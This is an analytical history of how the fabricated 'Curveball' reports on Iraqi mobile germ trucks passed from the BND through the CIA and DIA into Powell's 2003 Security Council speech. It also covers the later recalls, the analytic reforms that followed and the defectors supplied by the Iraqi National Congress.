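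In February 2011 he gave the Guardian a different reason. Arab News' *Iraqi defector fabricated WMD intelligence* (2011) quotes him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime." He also said he already had asylum when he began to lie. International Business Times' *Janabi (Curveball) admits to lying about Iraqi biological weapons program* reports that he received asylum in 2000, three weeks before a German official first asked him about his work in Iraq.

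Janabi's dates conflict with other reports, though his account would seriously undermine the CIA's explanation if it were true. He told the Guardian that the BND approached him in March 2000, but the DIA had been distributing his reports since January of that year. The Los Angeles Times dates his asylum to 2001, which also contradicts him. His German asylum file would show which dates are right.

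Janabi had an obvious reason to prefer the political explanation, since lying to free his country would earn him more sympathy than lying to get a residence permit. He had also changed his account before. In 2005 a BND analyst said that Janabi had "no doubts to this day" about his story. The Independent reported that in 2008 he denied ever having made the claims.

Six months after the Guardian interview, he changed his account again. According to The Local, he told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that he had wanted more pressure on Saddam, but not a war. He also said he had not known he was talking to the BND and had thought his questioner was a weapons inspector. He is unlikely to have believed this throughout 20 months of questioning.

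His confession is much better evidence that he lied than of why he lied. Admitting the lie was embarrassing and agreed with the Iraqi records, while the motive he gave was flattering and rests on his word. The timing suggests that he started lying to get out of the camp, but he may also have hated Saddam, and thinking that the lie might hurt Saddam would have made it easier to keep telling.

### What the BND gained from him

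The CIA had no Iraqi spies with access to weapons programs, so the BND had something that Washington badly wanted. This must have gratified the BND, which had complained during the Cold War that the CIA treated it as second-class. The DIA's files listed Janabi as a "blue" source, which meant that the Germans would not let Americans interview him.

The BND told the Americans that Janabi hated them and spoke no English, but the second claim was false. When the American doctor came to take blood in May 2000, the BND introduced the doctor as a German. The doctor spoke poor German, so he kept quiet, and he was surprised to hear Janabi speaking excellent English to others in the room. A senior BND officer later admitted that Janabi had sometimes used English in his debriefings.

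His hatred of Americans is doubtful too. When investigators mentioned it to his mother in Baghdad, she looked shocked and took them to his old bedroom, where the walls were covered with posters of American rock stars. Janabi may still have told the BND that he hated Americans, and it may have believed him.

The BND also had legitimate reasons to keep him away from the CIA. Intelligence services routinely guard their sources, and a former CIA officer said that his own agency would never have let the Germans see one of its sources. If Baghdad had learned who Janabi was, it might have killed his family. So the false claim about his English does not show that the BND knew he was lying, though it did help prevent hostile questioning that would have exposed his story as false.

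### Private doubts and official support

In early 2001 the BND told the CIA that Janabi was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In the autumn of 2002 the BND's representative in Washington had lunch with Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe. According to Drumheller, the German said that Janabi was crazy and probably a fabricator, and that the BND would deny saying so if asked, to avoid embarrassment.

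The representative later denied it. According to Prados, the former CIA director George Tenet wrote in his memoir that the representative remembered warning only that Janabi was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Drumheller had reason to exaggerate the warning after the war, and the representative had reason to play it down. But even the milder version raised serious doubt about a source whose reports the BND never withdrew.

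On 20 December 2002 the BND again refused to let the CIA see Janabi, but agreed that the United States could use his information publicly if it protected him. The same day, CIA headquarters received a cable containing a letter to Tenet from the BND's president, August Hanning. Hanning has since said that he described his concerns about the information in a letter to Tenet, presumably this one. Early in 2003 CIA officers told their superiors that the BND could not vouch for the information, but would not publicly refute it as long as nobody attributed it to the BND.

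This arrangement suited the BND whether or not Janabi was lying. It could point to its confidential warnings if he was, and it had supplied the best source on Iraq's germ weapons if he was not. Publicly disowning him would have ended that advantage and exposed the BND's failure to check him. Hans Kundnani (2011) observes on his website that Germany had decided to oppose the war whether or not Iraq had the weapons. The government therefore had little need to find out, even though the source's weaknesses could have supported its case against the war.

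### The BND's defence

In 2005, five senior BND officials defended their agency to the Los Angeles Times. They said Janabi had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, that most of his information was second-hand, and that the Americans had exaggerated it. The officer who supervised the case said he was shocked by Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council, because we "had always told them it was not proven." The officials also said American colleagues had repeatedly assured them that three or four other sources supported Janabi, so they assumed Washington knew more than they did.

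Contemporary records support part of this. On 27 January 2003, nine days before the speech, a CIA station cabled that the BND had not been able to verify Janabi's reporting. The Americans had therefore been warned, so the BND is not solely to blame for how they used his claims.

But "not proven" is a much weaker warning than "probably a fabricator". If Drumheller's account of the lunch is accurate, the BND gave the stronger warning only in private and in a form it could deny.

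The BND's written reports were also incomplete. Robin Butler, who led a British inquiry into the pre-war intelligence, said the omissions had led Britain to assume the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores. Janabi had described only a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

Hanning went further in 2011, saying that the Americans had assured him the information would not appear in Powell's speech and that "The BND was burned," according to The Local. This seems to conflict with the fact that the BND agreed in December 2002 to public use of the information, unless the assurance came later and concerned only that speech. The CIA would not comment.

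Janabi himself has made a more damaging accusation. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel* reports that he told the Guardian he had retracted his story after the BND confronted him with a denial from his former boss, and that the BND continued to take him seriously. If so, the BND knew that its source had retracted the claim, not just that it was unproven. But Janabi is an admitted fabricator who would like to share the blame, and his account conflicts with the BND analyst's statement that Janabi had never wavered.

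The German parliament was not in a good position to investigate. Max Stadler, vice-chairman of the committee that supervised the BND, explained in DW's *Curveball Affair* (2008) that the committee would hear a report from the government but would not call witnesses.

### What the BND paid him

In 2005 Janabi was living in southern Germany under an assumed name. The BND had given him a furnished flat, language lessons and enough money to live on without working, and it had moved him twice because it feared for his life. The Local's *Citizenship for Iraqi informant 'Curveball' sparks questions* (2011) gives the best figure for the payments, citing a report by the broadcaster NDR that a BND front company in Munich, Thiele und Friedrichs, paid him €3,000 a month until the end of 2008. The CIA had withdrawn his reports more than four years earlier. The interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, the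 state where he became a German citizen in 2008, said the BND had started his application and guided it through.

None of this shows that the BND paid him to invent the trucks. His work with the service had put him in danger, and future informants would notice if it abandoned him. But the money also gave the BND control over what he said in public. In the summer of 2005 its officers told him that he would lose his salary, housing and protection if he spoke to the Los Angeles Times, and he did not give the interview. He confessed to the Guardian more than two years after the payments had reportedly ended.

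## How Curveball's claims reached the Security Council

The DIA's human intelligence arm, the Defense HUMINT Service, passed Janabi's claims to the other American agencies. According to the WMD Commission, the service issued 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, and the CIA issued five more in 2000 after its analysts met foreign intelligence officers. Senior officials had his claims by the spring of 2000. The claims became the main basis for the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate's judgement that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell presented them to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

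Defense HUMINT never tried to vet Janabi, although CIA operations officers routinely tried to vet even sources they could not meet. A Defense HUMINT official told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" for his reports, and that if analysts found the information believable, they had validated the source. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "serious lapse", and the commission agreed. An analyst can tell from a description whether a fermenter would work, but not whether the source ever saw one on a truck.

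Defense HUMINT replied that it could not vet Janabi because the BND denied Americans access to him. This defense had some merit, since the personnel file that later helped expose him was in an Iraqi government storeroom. But even a failed attempt would have left a record that nobody had checked his employment or travels.

### From "could have" to "has"

Before the Gulf War, American agencies thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. After Kamel defected, Iraq declared that it had made 30,165 litres. Analysts had underestimated the total by a factor of thirty and worried about making the same mistake again, but in the late 1990s they still acknowledged having no reliable evidence of new production. The WMD Commission traces how their wording changed after Janabi's reports arrived.

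| Date | Document or speaker | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | National Intelligence Estimate on biological weapons worldwide | Iraq was probably still working to develop and produce agents |
| December 2000 | Update to that estimate | New information suggested that Iraq had built a large, concealed production capability |
| December 2000 | CIA special report | One credible source suggested that Iraq had produced agents, but the agencies could not confirm it |
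| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq was still producing at least three agents |
| Late September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "We know" that Iraq had developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence), and most of the program was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War |

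By October 2001 the analysts had dropped the caution they showed the previous December, although most of the new reporting on mobile plants still came from Janabi. The October 2002 estimate also cited factories that could serve civilian or military purposes, and old stocks that Iraq had not accounted for. But analysts had known about such factories and stocks for years and had concluded from them only that Iraq could have biological weapons, so the estimate's stronger conclusion rested mostly on Janabi's account of plants on trucks.

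Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation was more careful, judging in March 2003 that the evidence needed to confirm the mobile plants had not yet been found. Its analysts may have seen less of Janabi's reporting, but their judgment shows that a government agency could examine the question just before the war and leave it open.

The American estimate attributed its claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", so readers could not easily see how much those claims depended on one man, Janabi. He had supplied about 100 reports on the plants, and the other sources had supplied one each.

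The estimate also described Janabi as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". According to the commission, this apparently meant only that his information was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it to mean that he could be trusted. The Admiralty system grades the source and the information separately, and an accurate grade for a source whom nobody had vetted would have been F, "cannot be judged". The estimate did not mention that American intelligence had no direct access to him, or that the BND was having trouble handling him.

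### What seemed to support him

On 20 December 2002, an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, drafted a memorandum listing the agency's reasons for believing Janabi. The list shows what the CIA treated as corroboration.

He cited the reports' technical detail and intelligence confirming that some of the buildings Janabi had described existed, including a Baghdad office building linked to weapons programs. The day before, Margaret Henoch, who headed the CIA group responsible for relations with Germany, had objected that this showed at most that Janabi had been to those places, and that he might have found some of his information in public sources.

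The assistant also wrote that American contractors had confirmed or replicated Janabi's design, and added "it works". A working copy would have shown that such a truck was possible, though not that Iraq had one. But Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, concluded that there had apparently been no copy. By his account, graphic artists at the contractor Battelle drew three vehicles for the CIA, apparently based on what CIA staff and Battelle thought such vehicles would need rather than on Janabi's descriptions. Nobody seems to have built a mock-up or grown germs in one.

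Leitenberg gives no source for this account of the drawings, and he acknowledges that later information could prove him wrong. McLaughlin's description is more modest than his assistant's. He said in 2005 that an independent laboratory had assessed the processes as "workable engineering designs". If Leitenberg is right, the CIA commissioned drawings of its own idea of a germ truck and then counted them as support for Janabi's account.

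Another item on the list was that UNSCOM had found Iraqi military documents discussing "mobile fermentation". In a later note with the same title, Leitenberg reports that an Iraqi general, al-Sa'adi, told UNSCOM in 1996 that he had suggested mobile production before 1990. UNSCOM's senior biological inspectors knew this and still thought it unlikely that such vehicles existed. The old proposal makes Janabi's story more plausible, but Iraq could have considered the idea and dropped it.

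The assistant's last reason was a report from another Iraqi asylum seeker, a civil engineer whom the WMD Commission calls the "second source". In June 2001 he told Defense HUMINT about a transportable facility that loaded germs into munitions at an arms complex south of Baghdad. This was his only report on the subject. He retracted it in October 2003, saying that the site had no equipment for making biological weapons and that he knew of no such production elsewhere. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why he had changed his story, but it gave them no further information. After the retraction he no longer supported Janabi's account, though his first story was not necessarily false, since American troops occupied Iraq by then and he may have had reasons to distance himself from a weapons program.

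Analysts also relied on a man the commission calls the "fourth source", who had provided one report of fermenters mounted on trucks and railway cars. Tenet told senators in September 2002 that this man corroborated Janabi. The CIA later discovered that the man was not the direct source of the information attributed to him. The remaining source came from an exile organisation, and two intelligence services had already judged him a fabricator.

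McLaughlin's assistant also mentioned a 2001 meeting at which several intelligence services had judged the core of Janabi's reporting "reliable". They were all judging the same man's account, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of it. One of the services had since reaffirmed its view, but would not give details of any source who might support him.

### How analysts explained the missing trucks

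Most analysts believed that the wall blocking the trucks' route at Djerf al-Naddaf was temporary, because information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken part of it and rebuilt it. This was a somewhat better reason for dismissing the wall than "denial and deception". Even so, their witness had left the wall out of both his detailed sketches and his model of the site. Satellite pictures showed that it had been there since May 1997, two months before he said he had helped to assemble a truck there.

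The analysts' handling of the civil engineer's claim is harder to defend. When satellite pictures did not show the transportable equipment he had described, they assumed the Iraqis were hiding it. In September 2001 the CIA told the secretary of defense that years of "fruitless searches" by UNSCOM showed that the mobile plants were well hidden. The WMD Commission observes that the analysts never seem to have considered that the searches had failed because the plants did not exist.

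Trucks are hard to find, so a failed search should have only slightly reduced confidence that the trucks existed. But the analysts counted it as evidence for Janabi's account, so further failed searches by satellites or inspectors probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

### The early warnings

In May 2000, a Defense Department doctor on loan to the CIA tested Janabi's blood and noticed that Janabi seemed to have a bad hangover. He passed this on informally, and the CIA's weapons analysts knew he was concerned that Janabi might be an alcoholic. A refugee who drinks may still be telling the truth, so the doctor's discovery that Janabi spoke excellent English was more significant. It meant that one of the BND's reasons for refusing access was false. The doctor's concern about the hangover reached supervisors on the operations side in an email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell spoke.

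In early 2001, the BND complained that it could not control or find Janabi. CIA operations officers passed the complaint to the agency's weapons analysts, but analysts at other agencies did not receive it.

In April 2002, another foreign service that received Janabi's reports gave the CIA a sharper warning. Its officers said they were inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. But they had found inconsistencies, and they considered some of his behaviour "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators". The service still officially supported his reporting, so CIA analysts could cite it for or against him, and they kept their confidence in him.

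Tyler Drumheller had lunch with the BND's Washington representative in late September or early October, around the time the estimate went to press. Drumheller told the commission he passed the warning to his superiors, his own staff and WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis. At the time he thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence for the mobile plants. BND officials later said they had assumed the same about the Americans.

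### The dispute in December 2002

Henoch's division began to press its doubts when it learned that the White House might use Janabi's claims in public. McLaughlin's assistant called a meeting for 19 December to settle the CIA's view of the claims. Before the meeting, Henoch emailed several operations officers to say that nobody had vetted Janabi and that the Germans had come to doubt him. But she also wrote that he had probably had "some access to some of this information" and that he might have been "embellishing, a bit" when he needed help with resettlement.

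By her own account and the assistant's, Henoch was much blunter at the meeting and argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball at all. A WINPAC analyst replied just as forcefully that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, meaning the man who had described the trucks and railway cars. The analyst also questioned whether Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge them.

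The analyst knew the reports better, but Henoch's questions were about Janabi himself, and more reading could not answer them. WINPAC also had something to lose, as Prados points out, because it had already used Janabi's claims in the October estimate. McLaughlin's assistant sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. The assistant understood what was at stake, and later said that without Janabi the biological assessment would have had one other human source and "not much more".

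In his memorandum, drafted the next day, he gave the analyst's reasons in full and played down Henoch's, but he noted near the end that the BND might be lowering its opinion of Janabi. When the analyst read the draft, she asked why the operations side had not told her this. Her complaint was reasonable if she had not already heard it, but WINPAC analysts later told the commission that Drumheller's division had informed them that even the Germans did not consider Janabi a good source.

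Henoch also recalled raising the matter with James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's operations side. She said he told her that she was not qualified to judge Janabi and that analysts should do it. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts. Defense HUMINT had taken the same position, so both services that collected intelligence from human sources had left the vetting to analysts who never met the sources.

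### What McLaughlin and Tenet heard

On 24 January 2003, headquarters asked its station in Germany for transcripts of Janabi's interviews within three days. The station replied on 27 January that it was still trying to get them. It warned that nobody had been able to verify his claims, described him as "problematical" and advised headquarters to think very seriously before using such information on so important a subject.

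Drumheller said he personally warned both of the CIA's leaders over the following days. He told the commission that when he saw a draft of Powell's speech, he crossed out the material from Janabi and asked to speak to McLaughlin. He said he told McLaughlin that afternoon that Janabi might be a fabricator, and McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." Around midnight on 4 February, Tenet phoned Drumheller at home to get a foreign official's number. Drumheller said he told Tenet during the call that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.

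McLaughlin did not remember the meeting or Drumheller suggesting that Janabi was a fabricator. His calendar listed a meeting with Drumheller on 28 January, but he said it was about something else, and a document from the time supports him. Tenet remembered calling in the early evening and said neither man had mentioned Janabi. Both former leaders told the commission it was inconceivable that they would have kept such a warning from Powell or let him use the material.

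McLaughlin also made the strong argument that if a German official had said in the autumn that Janabi might be a fabricator, CIA officers in Drumheller's division should have written this up at once as a formal notice. Nobody did so, either then or in the weeks after Powell's speech.

Several colleagues support parts of Drumheller's account. Henoch remembered Drumheller describing the conversation with McLaughlin soon after it supposedly happened. Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling him at some later point that he had raised his concerns with McLaughlin around the time of the speech. Both heard this from Drumheller, so they cannot confirm that the conversation took place, but Henoch's memory makes it less likely that Drumheller invented it after the war. Another officer recalled Drumheller telling him before the speech that the Germans thought Janabi was a "flake". The officer said he had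 emailed these concerns to one of McLaughlin's aides, but the aide remembered no such email.

McLaughlin recalled a passing mention of problems with Janabi. He also remembered asking the WINPAC analyst about Janabi in January or February and getting strong assurances. He probably asked because he had heard doubts.

Drumheller's story has problems too. In Prados's version, the draft that alarmed Drumheller in January was of President Bush's State of the Union address, not Powell's speech. Tenet wrote in his memoir that the 20 December cable containing the BND president's letter went to Drumheller, who never forwarded it. As a result, Tenet wrote, he knew only that the Germans had approved the use of the material. But Tenet's own chronology is doubtful. According to Prados, Tenet denies learning of any discrepancies in Janabi's story before early 2004, whereas the WMD Commission reports that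 he told the BND about serious discrepancies in late November 2003.

The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case against Janabi. It found that the criticism became milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the agency, which seems to best explain the conflicting memories. People in the office were using the word "fabricator", but on 3 February the division wrote to McLaughlin's assistant that the BND could not vouch for the information and was concerned that Janabi might not have had direct access. That was a serious warning, but a busy official could have taken it for the usual caution about a foreign source.

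The email was a reply to the assistant, who had written on McLaughlin's behalf to ask where Janabi was and how people in Germany might react after the speech. He had also mentioned the risk that Janabi might talk to the press. By then the CIA was at least as concerned about embarrassment as about whether the claims were true.

### Powell's speech

Powell tried hard to avoid using bad intelligence. From 29 January he and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters going through the draft item by item with Tenet and McLaughlin. Officials there told him that the reporting that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa was in doubt, so he dropped that claim. This suggests that he might well have cut the trucks from the speech too if someone had plainly warned him about Janabi. The commission found no evidence that anyone did.

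On 5 February Powell told the Security Council that an Iraqi chemical engineer had been present while a mobile plant was producing germs. He called this an "eye-witness account" and cited three other sources as corroboration: the civil engineer, the source who had described trucks and railway cars, and the exile organisation's man. None of the four turned out to be a sound witness to the mobile plants. Powell also showed the drawings of the trucks, which helped make the claim vivid.

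Some CIA officers were dismayed. Valerie Plame Wilson, who worked in the agency's counterproliferation division, recalls in her memoir that people there widely knew Janabi was not credible. On 11 February, part of the CIA's operations side wrote to Defense HUMINT that it was worried nobody had vetted him. A Defense HUMINT division chief told a subordinate that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Janabi might be unreliable. The subordinate replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks", in a message that went to the CIA by mistake.

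In May 2003 the CIA and the DIA published a paper on the two trailers that coalition forces had found in Iraq. The agencies acknowledged in the paper that Powell's description of the mobile plants had come mainly from one source. They described that source as an engineer who had "managed" one of the plants, a bigger role than the BND's officers remember Janabi claiming.

### Why the recall took until May 2004

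American analysts went to Iraq in the early summer of 2003 to investigate the trailers and Janabi's story. By the end of October, WINPAC analysts there had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Janabi's reporting was "all false". Other analysts and managers at headquarters still defended him. Most of the analysts stopped defending him in January 2004, when the CIA obtained his travel records. Tenet was briefed on the findings on 4 February. The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled the reports only in May, after a CIA officer had questioned Janabi in person.

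The CIA's inspector general later gave three reasons for the delay in correcting the record. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work first, the agency was still trying to get access to Janabi, and the managers of WINPAC's biological and chemical group were struggling to reconcile their analysts' views. WINPAC analysts told the commission that managers also worried about how a correction would look to the CIA's leadership and to officials elsewhere in Washington.

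Wanting an interview before declaring Janabi a fabricator was sensible, but the CIA had relied on about 100 of his reports without first insisting on one. While it waited, it could have attached a provisional warning to the reports, which would have been easy to withdraw if his story had held up.

The CIA was faster to recall the reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. The IAEA concluded in early March 2003 that the documents behind them were forgeries, and the CIA issued a recall notice at the beginning of April. The forgeries were much easier to prove, since the documents contained misspelled words and gave a date as a Wednesday when it had been a Friday. The CIA also had little choice once the IAEA had exposed them. No outside body had the means to expose Janabi, whom the BND was hiding.

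The correction was incomplete even in May 2004. Defense HUMINT had still not recalled or corrected the civil engineer's report when the commission finished its work in 2005, well over a year after he retracted it.

### What the reforms would have caught

After the war, Defense HUMINT began reissuing known fabricators' old reports with a fabrication or recall notice attached electronically. Had it done this earlier, the claims of the exile organisation's source would probably have stayed out of the October estimate and Powell's speech. The change would not have affected Janabi's claims, because nobody had issued a notice about him before the war. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished papers had relied on a particular report.

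Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, now set rules for what analysts write. Both date from January 2015, according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add numbered notes identifying the source of each judgement precisely enough for a reader to retrieve it. This should make it easier to find the conclusions that depend on a withdrawn report. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as his access, his motives and whether anyone has validated him.

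ODNI also "strongly" encourages analysts to assess their sources as a whole, including their weaknesses, which of them matter most and which really corroborate one another. Readers of the October estimate would have learned from an honest assessment of this kind that the case for mobile plants depended on one man whose handlers would not let American intelligence question him. This rule would have helped most, but it is still only a recommendation. Analysts must also take their descriptions of secret sources from the original reports, but Defense HUMINT had not vetted this source, so there was no vetting to describe.

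Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, with minor later amendments), covers analysts' reasoning. Analysts must explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, so the October estimate would have had to explain why "could have" had become "has". They must give the likelihood of a claim in standard terms (for example, "likely" means 55 to 80%) and keep it separate from their confidence in the evidence. They should also identify what would change their minds and assess plausible alternatives, which would have included the possibility that UNSCOM had found no trucks because there were none.

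The standards depend on the judgement of the people applying them. The WINPAC analyst sincerely believed Janabi, and might have described him favourably and dismissed the alternatives in a sentence. ODNI reasonably lists "possible denial and deception" among the things analysts should consider when they describe a source, but someone who already believes in the trucks could use it to excuse the lack of evidence for them.

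The directives govern written analysis, so they would also have done little about the warnings that CIA officers gave one another in conversation. Nor do they cover a secretary of state's speech. Directive 206 even requires agencies to remove sourcing details from papers they release to the public. Drumheller's division could have issued a formal notice in the autumn of 2002 without any new rule, and it would have been harder to overlook than spoken warnings.

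The commission also thought the CIA's leaders should have pushed harder for access to Janabi, even if it damaged relations with Germany. Tenet personally intervened in late November 2003 to seek that access. The BND's head agreed to allow it in December, although several of his senior officers threatened to resign over the decision.

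## Witnesses and claims supplied by exile organisations

One of the four sources Powell cited for the mobile plants was an Iraqi major whom the DIA had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. American officers had questioned him themselves, so they could not blame a foreign service for denying them access. The Iraqi National Congress, an umbrella organisation of exiles under Ahmad Chalabi, had introduced him. It wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

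In August 2002, when American analysts had begun citing the major again, another exile organisation, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The sites were real, although the council wanted its own government removed just as badly.

### The Congress as a broker

The United States paid the Iraqi National Congress to gather information about Iraq through the Information Collection Program. According to GPO (2006), responsibility for handling the information moved from the CIA to the State Department and then, in October 2002, to the DIA. The CIA and the State Department both distrusted Chalabi. Senator John Rockefeller said in the Congressional Record (2006) that intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned that hostile services had penetrated the group and that it would use its American connections to pursue its own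 agenda.

The Iraqi National Congress found Iraqis with something to tell, smuggled at least one of them out of the country, and introduced them to American debriefers. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) summarises a Senate inquiry's account of these sources, which identified them only by number. The Congress supplied five sources at first, and after the DIA took over, it drew another fourteen from in and around the organisation. In March 2002 the Congress also handed over about 300 documents, which were fairly reliable on how Saddam's army was organised but less reliable on his secret police.

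A broker can choose which witnesses outsiders meet, and can talk to them first. The Congress also took its witnesses to the press. It introduced a former captain, the Senate's Source Four, to a journalist before any American intelligence officer had spoken to him, and the journalist's article called him an "Iraqi terror school instructor". When the CIA and the FBI questioned him in October 2001, he said he had only handled supplies, such as weapons, for trainees at a camp called Salman Pak. CIA analysts had this account to compare with the press version, and they later noted that the press had embellished his story.

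Direct questioning also exposed Source Eighteen, the Congress's most inept witness. When the DIA debriefed this supposed nuclear engineer in February 2003, he could not discuss advanced mathematics and described types of reactor that do not exist. According to Orton, he went to the bathroom whenever a question flustered him and came back with new recollections, and once he seemed to be checking notes. The DIA dropped him without issuing any reports.

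### The major and the missing recall

The major was more plausible. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war* names him as Harith. He left Iraq in late 2001, and the Iraqi National Congress's Washington representatives brought him to the DIA in February 2002. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) records that the officer who debriefed him found some of his information accurate but much of it embellished, and thought someone had coached him.

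The DIA included none of this in the report it issued in March based on his information. It described him as a first-time source "who is considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph. On the Admiralty scale, a first-time source should be graded F, which means that the source's reliability cannot be judged.

The major claimed that Iraq had decided in mid-1996 to set up mobile laboratories for germ research, to evade UN inspectors. He said he did not know exactly what research they did. He said nothing about producing germs on trucks, which was Janabi's central claim, so his account, even if true, would have only partly supported Janabi's.

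Doubts about him accumulated quickly. Orton reports that a foreign service interviewed him in December 2001 and found him unreliable. In March 2002, against the DIA's express instructions, he took part in a media event that the Congress had organised, and the DIA ended contact with him. The CIA gave a different reason in April, writing that the DIA had done so after four meetings because it suspected he was a fabricator, though both reasons may be true.

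In May the DIA issued a fabrication notice calling his information unreliable and in some instances "pure fabrication". The notice also said that the polygraph examiner had not fully explored some areas. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) reports that, according to the notice, the Congress had coached him before he met Western intelligence officers.

But the DIA left the March report in circulation. Officials there later said the notice was only meant to "warn the intelligence community". It may have warned people who read it in May and remembered it, but an analyst who searched the files for mobile laboratories that summer would still have found the March report, with its references to a reliable source and a polygraph.

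In July 2002 the senior intelligence analyst for the Near East warned an assistant secretary of state about the major's reliability. That same month, according to the WMD Commission, the agencies told senior policymakers that Iraq had transportable germ plants "according to defectors", and the major was one of the three they cited. He also appeared in five CIA assessments, the October estimate and Powell's speech. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, President Bush used the major's claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address. *Source wasn't trusted*, in The Vindicator, reported that George Tenet acknowledged in February 2004 that analysts had "missed a notice" about a source who had fabricated information.

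The October estimate named the major and stated that he was associated with the Congress, so its readers could suspect his motive. But they lacked the more useful fact that the agency that had questioned him no longer believed him.

### Al-Haideri's hidden sites

The Congress also promoted Adnan al-Haideri, a civil engineer who said he had helped renovate about twenty secret weapons sites. He said some were in underground wells and private villas, and one was beneath a Baghdad hospital. The Congress arranged for Judith Miller of The New York Times to interview him, and the paper put his story on its front page on 20 December 2001.

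He had Iraqi government contracts with technical specifications, and the White House mentioned them when it cited him in a public paper in September 2002. The contracts helped vet him but did not corroborate his claim, because a specification for a sealed, well-ventilated room could describe an ordinary laboratory or a hospital ward.

American officials could not make a simple check of his story until after the invasion, which the story had helped to justify. In early 2004, they took him back to Iraq to point out the sites. Knight Ridder's newspapers reported that the officials found no sign that Iraq had used the sites for weapons. That May, The New York Times told readers that it and the administration seemed to have been taken in.

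### How much the Congress mattered

In a passage reproduced by 911plus, the WMD Commission reported that sources connected with the Iraqi National Congress had "a minimal impact on pre-war assessments". Two of them appeared in the October estimate, and the agencies later judged both to be fabricators. One was the major. The other described a possible new nuclear facility, and the CIA concluded that the Congress had been directing him. Kerr reports that the Iraq Survey Group investigated the site and found no evidence of nuclear work. The CIA and the DIA now doubt that the man ever visited it, and some officials think he may have heard about it from someone else.

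The commission based its verdict on the CIA's own post-war investigations, which makes it more believable, because the CIA disliked Chalabi and would have gained by blaming him. Orton says the CIA tried to blame him by spreading stories in the press that Chalabi had coached Janabi. The verdict also fits what is known about the estimate, which relied mostly on Janabi for its claims about the mobile plants and on the aluminium tubes for its nuclear judgement.

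A second Senate inquiry, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006), concluded that the agencies had used "false information from INC-affiliated sources", according to Kerr. Mazzetti (2006), in *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, wrote that it sharply criticised the administration for relying on the INC. This and the earlier finding can both be right, because false reports can get into an estimate without changing its conclusions.

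The larger disagreement is about information that never passed through an estimate. Kerr notes that the 2006 inquiry covered only what the Iraqi National Congress gave to intelligence agencies. In June 2002 the Congress told a Senate committee in a memorandum that its information also went to officials in the offices of the secretary of defense and the vice president. Several Democratic senators drew attention to this and to the White House paper that had cited al-Haideri. Nobody could measure the effect of these channels from the October estimate. An official who had already read al-Haideri's story might have found the estimate's claims less surprising.

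The DIA also kept issuing reports based on information from the Congress's sources after the estimate came out. According to one from November 2002, Iraq was smuggling chemical and biological weapons to Syria. Another, from January 2003, described unspecified nuclear activity at two sites.

Orton thinks critics have treated the Congress unfairly. He quotes a passage from the 2006 volume that found "no indication" that the Congress's sources had deliberately given false information. This is hard to reconcile with the fabrication notice, or with the man who described imaginary reactors. The volume also prints individual senators' additional and minority views, so the passage may not be the committee's finding. Orton is more persuasive about Source One, a witness supplied by the Congress who told his debriefers when he was only guessing about suspected weapons facilities. Agency analysts extrapolated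 from those guesses, and their conclusions then circulated as if he had vouched for them.

### Khidhir Hamza and the "professional liar"

Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who had worked on Iraq's nuclear program, seems to have had a looser tie to the Congress than his frequent appearance in lists of its defectors suggests. In his memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, he describes fleeing in 1994 to northern Iraq, where the Congress had a base and put him in touch with the CIA by telephone. The CIA later resettled him in the United States. The Congress's early help does not show that it supplied or shaped what he said years afterwards.

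In July 2002 Hamza told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq could have enough bomb-grade uranium for three weapons by 2005. He had left Iraq eight years earlier, and he attributed part of this claim to German intelligence, although his reputation came from having worked inside the program. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the program had ended in 1991.

Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar" in Amman in 1995, after Zifferero linked Hamza to a document that Kamel and Zifferero both considered a fake. According to UNSCOM's note, Kamel also said Hamza was useless and always looking for promotion.

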